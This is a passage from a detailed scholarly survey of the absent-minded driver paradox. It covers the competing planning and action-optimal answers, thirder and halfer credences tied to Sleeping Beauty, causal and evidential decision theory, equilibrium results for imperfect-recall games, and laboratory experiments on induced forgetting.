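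An algorithmic model of the driver, such as Binmore wanted, would replace the phrase "the driver decides" with a procedure, specifying what it stores, when it runs and which later steps its output controls. One could then simulate many trips and compare the payoffs. Wei Dai's world program is a model of this kind, in which the same function runs at both intersections and cannot rewrite itself. The driver in the confirm-or-replace test runs a program that can rewrite itself. The best behaviour differs between the two programs, even though the standard of rationality is the same. However, a modeller has to answer the four questions to write either program, so writing one makes the answers explicit but is not a way to discover them.

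In the later part of *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*, Halpern proposed a way to state some of the missing facts, with a model that includes a formal language for describing what a decision-maker knows about the strategy he is using. Piccione and Rubinstein call the paper the only one in the symposium that tries to extend the standard model in this way, and they trace some of its elements to work in computer science.

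The match-nature game shows why such a language is useful. Suppose the player planned to guess right, but sees the chance move go left and switches to continuing and guessing left. If she still knows later which strategy she is using, she will guess left after left and right after right. But she makes both guesses in the same information set, where a strategy has to give the same action. Halpern and Pass report Halpern's diagnosis that if she always knows her current strategy and may change it, the information sets no longer describe what she knows. *From rules to runs* (2015) adds that a player who memorises her strategy and its changes in effect mimics someone with perfect recall.

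This knowledge would remove the driver's problem. He could set out with one rule, switch to another at the first intersection and continue. At the next intersection he would recognise the new rule as a sign that he had already passed one, so he would exit and get home every time. An absentminded driver must therefore lack either this knowledge or the freedom to change his rule. The argument for 4/9 assumes that a change made at X lasts until Y without his noticing it at Y, a substantial assumption that does not appear in the tree.

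*From rules to runs* makes a similar distinction between the rules of a game and what a player knows during a course of play. In one example, the game may go on forever, and a player cannot tell two states apart when she first reaches them. The rules do not determine whether she can tell them apart after her own moves bring her back to them; that depends on what one assumes about her.

Some gaps in the description are harmless in the driver's case. Halpern and Pass ask what happens if a player forgets even the strategy she began with. Suppose that in the match-nature game a correct guess scores 3 and a wrong one scores −6, whichever way the chance move went. She can do equally well by continuing only after left and guessing left, or by continuing only after right and guessing right. Either plan averages 2.5. If she cannot remember which one she chose, she does not know what to guess, and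 Halpern and Pass suggest that she might prudently stop every time, for a sure payoff of 2. The driver doesn't face this difficulty because he has only one best strategy, so he can work it out again if he forgets it.

Rapsch complains more broadly that game theorists use terms such as "strategy" and "equilibrium" in different formal frameworks without clearly linking their meanings, and proposes a general formal language for comparing them. This language could help separate the senses in which people call the driver's rule "consistent", but the driver would still need a reason to care about one sense more than another.

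### A definite answer for each description

A problem can lack an answer as stated and still have one for every way of completing it. The quickest route to the station depends on whether the traveller has a car, but once that is known, the question has only one reasonable answer. Defenders of 2/3 can say the same about the driver. Each full description of the problem may have a determinate answer, and Piccione and Rubinstein concede that adding the missing assumptions removes the paradox.

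The critics also agree much more on the answer than on the assumptions behind it. By Piccione and Rubinstein's own count, Battigalli, Halpern, Gilboa, and Aumann, Hart and Perry all arrive at 2/3, so a driver who is unsure which of their four frameworks applies to him does not need to find out before he acts. This agreement weakens the suggestion that the experts' differences leave him without guidance, though it does not prove that 2/3 is correct.

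The story also settles some of the four questions. The driver has a planning stage at the bar, and he learns nothing on the road that would make it worth putting off his decision, at least if he judges policies by the trip. If he has a coin, the fourth question is settled too. The remaining question is whether a change of rule at one intersection carries over to the next. Lipman's description differs from the rest on this question and leads to 4/9, so the reply is incomplete without a reason to set that description aside. Piccione and Rubinstein stop there because they find both answers intuitive, but that does not show that the two are equally good.

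Halpern and Pass distinguish two questions. They define an *ex ante* form of sequential equilibrium, in which players choose their strategies before the game and are committed to them, and discuss an *interim* form, in which players may reconsider at each information set. The two forms coincide under perfect recall but can differ without it. Milano and Perea object to an earlier version of this work because it makes the driver certain that he is at the first exit, when the problem depends on his not knowing which exit he is at. This objection is strong against an account of what he should believe on the road, but it matters less when assessing a plan he is already committed to.

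### The driver without a coin

Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest when the driver cannot randomise, and in this case the frameworks no longer agree.

| How the driver assesses his rule | With a coin | Without a coin |
|---|---|---|
| From the bar | 2/3 | Always continue |
| On the first visit only (Halpern) | 2/3 | Always continue |
| By his present turn only (Aumann, Hart and Perry; Gilboa; Battigalli) | 2/3 | No rule passes |
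| By a full review at each intersection, with his belief held fixed | 4/9 | No rule passes |
| By evidential decision theory, with thirder credence | About 0.53 | Always continue |

Without a coin to flip, Gilboa's two agents have the same difficulty as Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver. If both always continue or both always exit, either agent could raise their average payoff to 2 by switching alone.

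This is a serious difficulty for the reply, because a complete description of the problem does not guarantee an answer by every standard. Someone who rules out coins but otherwise answers all four questions as Aumann, Hart and Perry do may still find that no rule passes the test at the intersection. The conflict between the driver's plan and his expected payoff on the road therefore returns under the assumption that was supposed to remove it.

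The trouble comes from having no random device, not from having a best plan that doesn't use one. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example where three lefts pay 1, random devices are available but the best plan is to go left every time. Going right at the first information set helps the player only if she also goes right at the second. If she takes her planned left at the second as fixed, she has no reason to leave her plan.

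Causal decision theorists would say that a driver who cannot randomise faces an *unstable* decision, in which settling on one act makes another preferable. Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, describes a man in Damascus who knows that Death has predicted where he will be tomorrow and will wait for him there. If he decides to stay, he has reason to flee to Aleppo, and if he decides to flee, he has reason to stay. Similarly, the more confident the driver is that he continues at exits, the better exiting looks. Schwarz finds that on one interpretation of the case, the instability remains even when the driver may randomise.

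According to Milano and Perea, Schwarz's paper *Lost memories and useless coins* suggests that deliberation may leave a driver without a coin undecided. He would be indifferent when his probability of continuing is 2/3 or 4/5, depending on whether one assumes a certain uniformity condition. The 2/3 is his degree of confidence that he will continue, not a rule he can follow, and he still has to turn or drive on.

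One could answer that a real motorist always has something to randomise with, such as the last digit on the next car's number plate. Aumann, Hart and Perry apparently expected others to agree that the version without randomising is "not particularly interesting". Piccione and Rubinstein replied that it is not at all obvious that random elements are available. The number plate seems a fair answer for a man in a car, but it is less convincing for Isbell's organisation, which might have good reasons to give its agents a simple instruction that involves no chance.

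Those who judge the driver's rule by the whole trip do not need that answer. They tell him to always continue, for a payoff of 1, because the only other rule he can follow gives him 0. His expected payoff of 2 from exiting just once depends on his continuing at the other intersection, and they deny that he can count on this if he reasons the same way at both.

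## How likely is it that this is the first intersection?

If the driver reasons from his beliefs on the road, he needs a value for α, the probability that he is at X. Thirders set it at 1/(1+p) and halfers at 1 − p/2. The two values are close for most policies, but philosophers have argued over the difference for a quarter of a century, mostly in discussing the Sleeping Beauty problem.

### Sleeping Beauty on the highway

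In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made famous in 2000, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how probable should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Thirders such as Elga answer 1/3, because over many runs one waking in three follows heads. Halfers such as David Lewis answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she has learned nothing about how it fell.

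The driver's coin likewise determines how many intersections he reaches. If the result is to exit at X, he reaches one, and if it is to continue, he reaches two that he cannot tell apart. Schwarz, like most writers, thinks it makes no difference if the experimenters toss Beauty's coin after the Monday waking. If they do, the order of events matches too. With a fair coin, the driver's three possible situations correspond to Beauty's three. With the planned coin, p = 2/3, the two camps divide his credence as follows.

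| Where the driver may be | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| At X, and the coin will say "exit" | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| At X, and the coin will say "continue" | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| At Y | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| Total for X (α) | 3/5 | 2/3 |

The thirder counts visits, while the halfer divides each trip's original probability among its visits.

### What a halfer has to think about the coin

Given that he is at X, the thirder assigns "exit" a probability of 1/3, which is the coin's actual chance of landing that way. The halfer must assign it 1/2, even though he has not yet tossed the coin.

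Suppose a passenger now tells the driver that this is X. Lewis would have him update in the ordinary way and believe that the car will exit here with probability 1/2. (Lewis accepted the matching result for Beauty, who on his view should put heads at 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.) A bookmaker can exploit this, even if a device tosses the coin and steers so that the news cannot affect the driving. In the bar, the driver thinks 2/3 of a dollar is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the car continues at X. At X, after hearing the news, he thinks half a dollar is fair for a ticket that pays a dollar if the car exits there. If he buys both at these prices, he pays about $1.17 for tickets that together always pay a dollar.

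Other halfers, known as double halfers, go back to the coin's chance when they learn where they are. They avoid this loss but still have trouble with the toss in front of them. In *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dadadarren (2021) points out that the driver's problem closely resembles an example that Michael Titelbaum devised to embarrass double halfers. Titelbaum adds a second, inconsequential toss on Tuesday and asks Beauty how likely it is that *today's* coin will land heads. A halfer has to say 5/8, although every coin in the story is fair. The driver's problem needs no extra coin, because he already tosses one at Y. With p = 2/3, a halfer who hasn't been told where he is thinks that the toss he is about to make will come up "exit" with probability 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/3) = 4/9.

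Double halfing is also sensitive to details that ought not to matter. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule, which is to condition the probability of each whole course of play on its passing at least once through the player's current information set. Suppose each exit has a billboard that is independently red or blue with equal chance, and the driver sees a red one. A trip that ends at X shows him red with probability 1/2, and a longer trip shows him red at least once with probability 3/4. His probability for the disastrous area therefore falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Blue would have lowered it by the same amount, so he can predict the fall while he is still in the bar. As the number of colours grows, his probability approaches 1/5, which is the thirder's probability whatever the billboards look like.

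These seem to be serious problems for both kinds of halfer. The thirder has a different problem, because his view of how the trip will end changes when he arrives at an exit he was certain to reach.

### Does the trip gain value on the way?

In the 1997 symposium, Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern took the driver's policy as fixed and asked whether it is worth the same to him at an intersection as it was in the bar. When the driver is absentminded, arriving at an intersection can change the probabilities of the final destinations, which they call a probabilistic version of the paradox.

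The value of the 2/3 rule depends on which of two probability measures the driver uses. Under the first, the disastrous area, home and the motel keep their probabilities of 3/9, 2/9 and 4/9, and the rule is still worth 4/3. Under the second, he weights each trip by the number of intersections it contains. The trip to the disastrous area counts once and the others count twice, so the probabilities become 3/15, 4/15 and 8/15. The rule is then worth (4 × 4 + 8 × 1)/15 = 1.6.

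A driver who uses the second measure changes what he considers a fair price for the trip's payoff. In the bar he considers an offer of 4/3 fair, but at the first exit he would refuse it, even though he knew in the bar that he would get there and refuse.

This change in value is strange, but the driver's willingness to buy at the higher price is not enough to guarantee him a loss. Suppose a swindler buys the rights to the trip for 4/3 in the bar and offers to sell them back at an exit for 1.5. A driver who always accepts the second deal is offered it only at X, because he owns the rights again by the time he reaches Y. If he knows how the swindler works, he can infer from the offer that he is at X, where the rights are worth 4/3, and he should decline.

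### Schwarz's case for halfing

Schwarz thinks the change in value is the whole paradox and attributes it to thirding. He changes two quantities in the calculation at the intersection. The probability of being at X becomes 1 − p/2, and the probability that the coin lands on "continue", given that the driver is at X, becomes p/(2 − p) instead of p. Given that he is at Y, it remains p, because the toss at Y does not affect how many intersections the trip contains.

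The driver's probability of being at X and about to continue is now

(1 − p/2) × p/(2 − p) = p/2,

and his probability of being at Y is also p/2. In both cases he has one further toss between him and his destination, with prospects of 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. If he is at X and about to exit, he gets nothing. Adding these up gives p(4 − 3p), or 4p − 3p², the formula from the bar.

Changing α alone would not produce this agreement. If α were 2/3 and the coin kept its ordinary 1/3 chance of coming up "exit", the probability of ending up in the disastrous area would be 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, but a halfer should assign it 1/3.

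Schwarz finds the thirder's calculations unacceptable even when they recommend the right policy. Suppose the driver can randomize only by tossing a fair coin. In the bar, he values the plan of tossing it at each exit at 1.25. Aumann, Hart and Perry's formula, which holds his choice at the other exit fixed, values a toss at the present exit at 1.5 or more, so the two values differ whatever he expects to do at the other exit.

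Schwarz concludes that anyone who wants to apply decision theory to such cases should be a halfer. That follows only if a policy must be worth the same on the road as in the bar, and a thirder has a reason to deny this. He thinks he may already be at Y, where he can no longer take the wrong exit at X and the 2/3 rule is worth 2. The argument also assumes that whatever the driver chooses at one exit, he chooses at the other. It therefore supports a halfer who reasons evidentially, but leaves open what happens to one who does not.

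In *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver*, Baratgin and Walliser draw the opposite conclusion from the same case. In their framework, Elga's and Lewis's answers differ by a single parameter in Beauty's prior probability. Elga's answer fits a "fuzzy-minded" Beauty and Lewis's fits a "blank-minded" one, and Baratgin and Walliser find the first reading more natural. They then reinterpret the driver's problem in this framework and argue that it supports Elga.

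### Denying that the question has an answer

Some writers think both camps are wrong to look for α. dadadarren argues that "here" picks out a place only from the driver's own point of view, so there is no class of places over which he could distribute probability. One can reach the same conclusion from the definition of an event. An event should be either true or false on each run of an experiment, but on a trip past both exits, "I am at X" is true at one time and false at another. "I come to an exit at some point" is an event, but its probability is 1, so learning it changes nothing. The driver therefore keeps the probabilities he had in the bar and the plan they supported.

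dadadarren's evidence is a longer highway, which Aumann, Hart and Perry used. Leaving at its three exits pays 7, 0 and 22, and passing them all pays 2. The best plan is always to exit, for 7. Continuing with probability 1/2 pays only 6.5 per trip, but it is action-optimal too, and a driver who follows it gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 to being at the three exits and values his prospects at 50/7, or about 7.14. The worse policy therefore looks better from the road. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that drivers can coordinate only in the bar. dadadarren finds this ad hoc, and adds that if the planning payoff always decides the matter, the probabilities of location do no work.

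The example shows that a driver should not rank whole policies by their value on the road, but not that the probabilities in the sum are meaningless. A commenter on the post simulated many trips with p = 4/9 and found that the driver made 9/13 of his decisions at X, the fraction thirder credence predicts. The commenter accepted that figure as measurable and rejected only its use for choosing a policy.

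Another commenter replaced the driver with several people who reason alike and are randomly assigned to the intersections. When the car arrives, a person can ask how likely it is that he is at the first intersection, and nobody doubts that this question has an answer. dadadarren agrees, because random assignment makes this an ordinary probability. On dadadarren's view, then, the same calculation is valid for separate people but meaningless for one forgetful driver. That is hard to believe without a better explanation of why forgetting would make it meaningless.

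Small values of p raise a further difficulty. A driver who always exits can be certain that he is at X, and dadadarren's own working gives this a probability of 100%. If the driver continues once in a thousand times, he should surely still be almost certain. If he can be almost certain, it is hard to see why he can't be three-fifths confident. Most philosophers would define an event as Milano and Perea do, using centred possibilities, which specify a time as well as a trip.

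### Pairing a credence with a decision theory

To decide what to do, the driver needs a view about what follows from his present choice, as well as beliefs about his location. Bets on Beauty's coin are the simplest illustration. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a post on Schwarz's blog, describes a bet that wins Beauty $60 if the coin landed heads and costs her $80 in total if it landed tails, because she will take it at both wakings.

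If Beauty takes the bet whenever it is offered, she loses $10 per experiment on average, so she ought to refuse it. An evidential halfer does refuse, because she counts both $40 losses and values the bet at ½ × 60 − ½ × 80 = −10. The post holds, however, that Beauty should not be an evidential decision theorist. A causal halfer counts only the $40 she could lose today, values the bet at +10 and accepts. A causal thirder also counts only today's $40, but refuses because she gives tails a probability of 2/3.

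An evidential thirder also refuses this bet, but she would accept one that costs $100 on heads and wins $40 at each waking on tails. That bet also loses $10 on average, but she values it at −⅓ × 100 + ⅔ × 80 = +20 because she counts the second waking twice, once in her credence and once in her payoff.

The driver's policies follow the same pattern.

| Credence | Decision theory | Chance of continuing, p | Average payoff per trip |
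|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | Causal | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Thirder | Evidential | About 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Halfer | Evidential | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Halfer | Causal, with the coin's known chance at X | About 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Halfer | Causal, with Schwarz's probabilities for the coin | No stable policy | None |

The causal thirder is Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver, and the evidential thirder gets Milano and Perea's figure. The evidential halfer calculates his payoff with the formula from the bar, so he must agree with the plan. He still differs from the causal thirder in how he values the 2/3 rule on the road, at 4/3 rather than 1.6. Without a coin, the evidential halfer always continues, while the causal thirder has no rule that passes his test.

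The causal halfer needs two rows because his credence leaves it unclear what he should expect of the coin. Let q be his chance of continuing at the other intersection. He is at X with probability 1 − q/2, so exiting now is worth 2q and continuing now is worth (1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) + q/2. These are equal when 3q² − 13q + 8 = 0, which gives q ≈ 0.743. If he judges a coin at X by its known chance, every coin is equally good at that value of q, including one with p = 0.743, so that policy is stable.

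Schwarz derives the same number, but with p/(2 − p) in place of the known chance, the number marks only the point at which the driver switches between exiting for certain and continuing for certain. If he expects to use q = 0.743, each of these options is worth about 1.49 to him, while tossing the coin is worth 1.32, so he would prefer either option to the coin.

In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz shows this with simpler payoffs, 1 for home and 0 for anything else. The best plan is then to toss a fair coin, which is worth 1/4. A causal halfer who expects to toss it would rather continue for certain, which is worth 3/8 by Schwarz's formula. (The post gives 1/2 because it leaves one term at its fair-coin value.) Whatever coin the driver expects to use, his best option is to act without tossing one.

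As a solution, Schwarz suggests in the draft that even a causal decision theorist should ignore the possibility that the driver chooses differently at different exits, because the driver is certain that he won't. That would give the causal halfer the answer 2/3. But it would also change the causal thirder's answer from 2/3 to 0.53, and most causal decision theorists would say that it abandons their theory.

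### What the general results establish

Tewolde and colleagues credit this picture to work that includes Briggs (2010) and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022). They study two pairings of a decision theory with a belief rule, for any one-player game with imperfect recall. The first pairs causal decision theory with *generalised thirding*, which divides the probability of reaching each decision point by the expected number of visits to its information set. The second pairs evidential decision theory with generalised double halving. Piccione and Rubinstein defined both belief rules in 1997, calling them "consistency" and "z-consistency".

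A policy is an equilibrium of a pairing if a player who reasons that way never wants to depart from it. Tewolde and colleagues prove, following Oesterheld and Conitzer, that every planning-optimal policy is an equilibrium for the evidential halfer, and that every equilibrium for the evidential halfer is also one for the causal thirder. Neither statement holds in reverse.

Schwarz claims in a draft that if the first exit also led to a motel worth 1, no policy would meet Aumann, Hart and Perry's two conditions. This is wrong, because the theorem implies that the best plan meets them. That plan is to continue with probability 1/2, and a driver who does so at the other exit is indifferent between exiting and continuing at this one.

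*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly a causal thirder can do on a highway where the only payoff is 6, for continuing twice and then exiting. A causal thirder who always exits gets nothing, but he sees no reason to change because he is certain he is at the first exit, and if he continued once, he would still exit at the next. An evidential halfer would see a reason to change, because tossing a fair coin at every exit averages 0.75. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which averages 8/9.

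With a single information set, as on both highways, the evidential halfer's equilibria are exactly the planning-optimal policies. With more than one, he can also settle on a policy that isn't optimal. In an example from the 2023 paper, a player chooses left, centre or right at an information set she may visit twice, and then up or down at another. She gets 1 for right then down, 5 for left, then right, then up, and 0 otherwise. If she always goes right and then down, she can't gain by changing her behaviour at either set alone. But she would average 5/4 if she changed both, choosing left and right with equal probability and then going up.

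The causal thirder's weaker test is easier to apply. Tewolde and colleagues note that one can check whether a policy passes by comparing the available actions one at a time, but that nobody knows a simple way to check whether a policy satisfies an evidential halfer when there is absentmindedness.

These results don't establish what the driver should believe. If 2/3 is the right policy, that counts against the evidential thirder and the causal halfer, but it leaves a choice between a causal thirder with α = 3/5 and an evidential halfer with α = 2/3. Schwarz can therefore cite the example in support of his view, and so can Baratgin and Walliser. The results also depend on using the planning payoff as the standard of success, so they cannot persuade someone who thinks the driver should revise his plan.

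Conitzer is similarly cautious in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*. He finds that in additive games, where the payoffs from separate occasions add up, causal thirders maximise the payout expected beforehand and halfers sometimes do not, but he does not think this necessarily settles what Beauty should believe. Unlike bets offered at every exit, the driver's own payoffs are not additive, because whether he gets home depends on his choices at both intersections.

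Another danger is choosing beliefs because they support a particular policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from the idea that someone facing Newcomb's problem might be in a simulation run by the predictor. If she gives that some probability, causal decision theory may favour taking only the closed box, because doing so in the simulation would cause the predictor to fill it. This gives her a reason to take one box if she has grounds to believe in the simulation, but the good result is not such a ground. The driver likewise needs a reason for his α other than its agreement with his plan.

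Philosophers are still looking for an answer. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) imagines that Sleeping Beauty dreams. She gives heads a probability of 1/2 while dreaming, and lowers it when she wakes and takes into account that she has been woken today. This much follows from principles that Lewis's followers accept, but Ackermans needs two further assumptions to reach 1/3. Schwarz has suggested that in one variant of the problem, the right credence may depend on the choice between causal and evidential decision theory. Beauty can be confident that if she wakes on Tuesday, she will revise her beliefs by the same rule she used on Monday. She has to decide whether to count Tuesday's use when she assesses the rule, just as the driver has to decide whether to count his choice at the other intersection when he assesses his choice at this one.

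## Payoff per trip, payoff per intersection, and how people behave in experiments

The driver can judge a policy by its average payoff per trip, or by its average payoff per intersection visit, counting each trip's payoff once for every intersection he reaches. The first average is highest when he continues with probability 2/3, and the second when he continues with probability 0.53. To choose between these policies, he has to know which average to maximize.

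### Two averages of the same trips

Suppose the driver makes 900 trips with p = 2/3. He leaves at X on 300 of them and gets nothing, leaves at Y on 200 for a payoff of 4 each, and passes both exits on 400 for a payoff of 1 each. The total is 1,200, or 1.33 per trip.

On these trips he visits 1,500 intersections, one on each of the 300 short trips and two on each of the other 600. A log with one entry per visit, recording that trip's final payoff, would contain 300 entries of 0, 400 of 4 and 800 of 1. These add up to 2,400 and average 1.6, which is the value a thirder places on the 2/3 rule once he is on the road, and its value under the second of Grove and Halpern's measures. The same difference arises with class sizes. If a college has one class of 10 students and one of 90, the average class size is 50 when averaged over classes but 82 when averaged over students.

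| Chance of continuing, p | Intersections visited in 900 trips | Total payoff | Average per trip | Average per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| About 0.53 | 1,375 | 1,148 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| 4/9 | 1,300 | 1,067 | 1.19 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 900 | 1 | 1 |

The 4/9 policy maximizes neither the average payoff per trip nor the average payoff per intersection, and another policy does better on both. Someone who defends it has to argue that a driver following it would find no reason to change it when reconsidering at an intersection.

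### The double-counting objection

Over 900 trips, a driver who lowers his probability of continuing from 2/3 to 0.53 loses about 52 in total payoff. He turns off at X about 125 more times, gets home about 24 more times, and reaches the motel about 150 fewer times. His average payoff per intersection visit still rises. Each extra turn at X adds only one 0 to the log, while each motel trip he avoids removes two 1s, which are below the average of 1.6. The objection to 0.53 is that the per-visit average counts the payoff from a trip through both intersections twice, although the driver receives it only once.

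Counting such a trip twice is sometimes reasonable. If the driver's policy is fixed and he wants to know how well his trip is likely to end, given that he is at an intersection, a thirder will say he should count visits. But counting visits is a bad way to rank policies, because changing the policy changes the number of visits as well as the payoffs. The driver can raise the average payoff per visit just by making fewer visits on mediocre trips.

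Thirder credence is based on how often the driver would visit each intersection over many trips. A defender of 0.53 might reply that the driver is making one trip, not 900, and cares about his prospects now. But if he relies on those many trips for his beliefs, he needs a reason to ignore their payoffs.

### When the average per visit would matter

The best policy is still 2/3, not 0.53, even if someone pays the driver separately at every intersection. Suppose he receives the trip's payoff once for each intersection he visits, so that getting home brings him 8 and the motel brings him 2. His average per trip is then 8p − 6p², twice what it was, so the same p maximizes it. The separate payments do make 1.6 the right price for what he receives at one visit, so the second average is useful for pricing bets offered at every exit, such as those in Milano and Perea's argument.

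The best policy stays the same only because leaving at X pays 0. Adding 1 to every payoff would not change the best policy in the original problem. With a payment at every visit, however, the increase would reward the driver just for reaching another intersection. His best policy would then be p = 3/4, which is even further from 0.53.

Choosing p = 0.53 would be best if the number of intersection visits were fixed instead of the number of trips. Suppose the driver is allowed 1,500 visits in total and makes as many trips as he can. With p = 2/3, he makes 900 trips and collects 1,200. With p = 0.53, his trips are shorter on average, so he makes about 982 and collects about 1,252. Choosing p = 0.53 would also be best if someone drew one entry at random from a log of all his visits and paid him that amount. Neither arrangement is in the original story, where the driver makes one trip and is paid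 once.

### Forgetful programs and teams

Tewolde and colleagues (2024) distinguish two perspectives from which a player can value a change in her behaviour. She can ask how much it adds to her expected payoff as judged before the game (the *ex ante* perspective), or how much it adds from her current situation onwards (the *de se* perspective, Latin for "about oneself"). In their example, a player with perfect recall nearly always goes right at her first move, but with a small probability ε she goes left and reaches a point where a different second move would gain her 1. The change is worth 1 to her once she is there, but only ε as judged before the game, because she reaches that point only with probability ε.

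They grant that the de se perspective might suit people, who care about how their actions affect their current selves. But they argue that the ex ante perspective is more suitable for a program or a team, even if the agent can decide only for its present information set or its present turn.

The argument is brief, but their examples of why programs and teams forget make it plausible. Developers sometimes let a program discard unimportant details of the past so that it can model the present in more detail, as they did with the first programs to play no-limit Texas hold'em poker at a superhuman level. A driving assistant that steps in when a motorist makes a serious error has to judge his skill, but privacy rules may forbid it to store anything about him. The members of a team may share a goal but be unable to communicate. In each case someone wants a good result from the whole task, and nobody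 separately cares how things look from one decision point. The same is true of Isbell's organisation. Applying the argument to the absent-minded driver also requires assuming that he cares only about where the trip ends, which is how the story describes him.

The choice of perspective affects only some answers. If the driver changes only his present turn, the ex ante gain is the gain he calculates at the intersection multiplied by a fixed positive number, so 2/3 passes the test from either perspective. If he treats his choice as setting both turns and adjusts his belief about his location to match, the ex ante payoff is (1 + p)/2 times the value he calculates at the intersection, and that factor varies with the policy. A thirder who reasons this way therefore gets 0.53 at the intersection but 2/3 from the ex ante perspective, without having to become a halfer.

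Some double counting can remain even from the ex ante perspective. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their formula for changing only the present turn may give unreasonable values when the change is large. If the driver always continues and considers exiting just once, the formula takes his payoff of 1, subtracts the 1 he would lose at X and adds the 3 he would gain at Y, which gives 3. But a driver who exits at X never reaches Y, and a single exit at a randomly chosen intersection would average only 2. The formula still gives the correct sign for the change in payoff, and the equilibrium test uses only the sign.

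Tewolde and colleagues also see a technical advantage in avoiding de se reasoning, which requires beliefs even at information sets the player would never reach. The calculation can then involve dividing by zero. The driver always reaches his information set, so this advantage does not help decide his case.

Later work has extended the study of deliberate forgetting. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) includes a game in which giving one player perfect recall would hurt both. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) treats the one-player problem as maximising the expected payoff of the whole problem, which is a polynomial. For the driver, it is 4p − 3p². The paper uses the payoff per trip as its standard, which is weak evidence that the standard is correct.

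### Making people forget

Absentmindedness is common in ordinary life but harder to produce in a laboratory. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, mention that two of their mothers take daily blood pressure pills and often cannot remember whether they have taken that day's pill. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that standard experimental methods cannot induce absentmindedness, so they tested Gilboa's two-agent version, with pairs of people playing the agents. When the experimenters kept re-pairing participants at random, the results strongly supported the equilibrium that matches the planning-optimal policy.

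*Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (Deck and Sarangi, 2006) reports that participants in Huck and Müller's other treatment, who kept the same partner, learned to coordinate so that one exited and the other stayed. A lone driver cannot coordinate this way. Deck and Sarangi also object that pairs may exit less often than a single forgetful person would, because people may be reluctant to gamble with someone else's money or may like to leave a partner something to decide.

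Deck and Sarangi therefore tried to make individuals forget. They recruited 54 students, often in busy places such as the student union, and gave each a handheld computer. In each of 30 five-second rounds, a student saw a map with three payoffs and chose to exit or stay, while also matching a letter for ten cents. Every map came up twice, with the first choice applied to the first exit and the second choice to the second exit. In a memory test afterwards, the students correctly classified an average of 7.53 maps out of 14, when guessing would have given 7.

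One map paid 1, 5 and 2, which is the driver's problem with 1 added to each payoff. On that map, 65% of the students took the first exit and 22% stayed both times. In a final phase, the students chose one action to apply at both exits, and on this map 54% chose to stay although they had taken the first exit earlier. Deck and Sarangi (2009) concluded in *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab* that the behaviour was consistent with a large portion of the students falling prey to the paradox.

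Levati and colleagues point out that the comparison is imperfect because students could vary their choices in the timed rounds but not in the final phase. Someone who follows the best plan, staying with probability 2/3 at each exit, will take the first exit a third of the time, but should still choose "stay" when only a fixed action is available. This difference can explain part of the 54% without any paradox.

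On another map, with payoffs of 2, 5 and 4, the best plan is to always stay, and a student following that plan gains nothing by exiting once on the road. Yet 64% took the first exit. Deck and Sarangi suggest that some students may have falsely remembered seeing the map before. Whatever the cause, it could also have raised the figure for the driver's map.

### Planning and acting with an urn

Levati and colleagues let 144 students in Jena, Germany, randomise in both stages of their experiment. In the first stage, the students planned by filling an imaginary urn for each map with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball from it at each exit. In the second stage, each map came back twice, mixed in with many others, and the student filled a new urn each time. This stage had 144 decisions and no time limit.

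Half of the students forgot only because of the number of maps, and their first urn always applied to the first exit. For the other half, the computer assigned the two urns to the exits in random order, so they could not have known where they were even with a good memory. Half of each group also guessed which exit they were at and bet on the guess, which made four groups of 36. One map paid 0, 40 and 10, which are the driver's payoffs times ten. On that map, the students chose the following average chances of continuing.

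| Group | When planning | When acting |
|---|---|---|
| Many maps, no guessing | 77% | 53% |
| Many maps, with guessing | 78% | 44% |
| Random order, no guessing | 80% | 76% |
| Random order, with guessing | 74% | 69% |

The experiment used ten sets of payoffs for which the second exit pays most. In all 40 comparisons, the students continued less often when acting than when planning. Levati and colleagues count the difference as statistically significant in all but three comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, it is not significant in five, all in the random-order groups. One of these five is in the third row of the table, where the payoffs are those of the driver problem.

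The 53% and 44% are close to the theoretical answers 0.53 and 4/9, but this is probably a coincidence, because the random-order groups had the same payoffs and continued much more often. The students' choices also depended on where they thought they were. In the many-maps group, those who guessed they were at the first exit continued 84% of the time on this map, compared with 32% for those who guessed the second. In the random-order group, where a guess was no better than a coin toss, the gap was smaller, at 75% against 59%. Levati and colleagues infer that people sometimes act as if they knew which exit they were at, which is not part of Piccione and Rubinstein's account.

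Two other explanations may account for part of the gap. The students always planned first, and they continued less often as the second stage went on, even in the random-order groups, where they could not infer the exit from the time. Some of the difference between the stages may therefore be drift over time. The gap with the driver's payoffs also fits Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation, because the students planned to continue more than two-thirds of the time, and someone who treats such a plan as fixed at the other exit does best to leave at this one.

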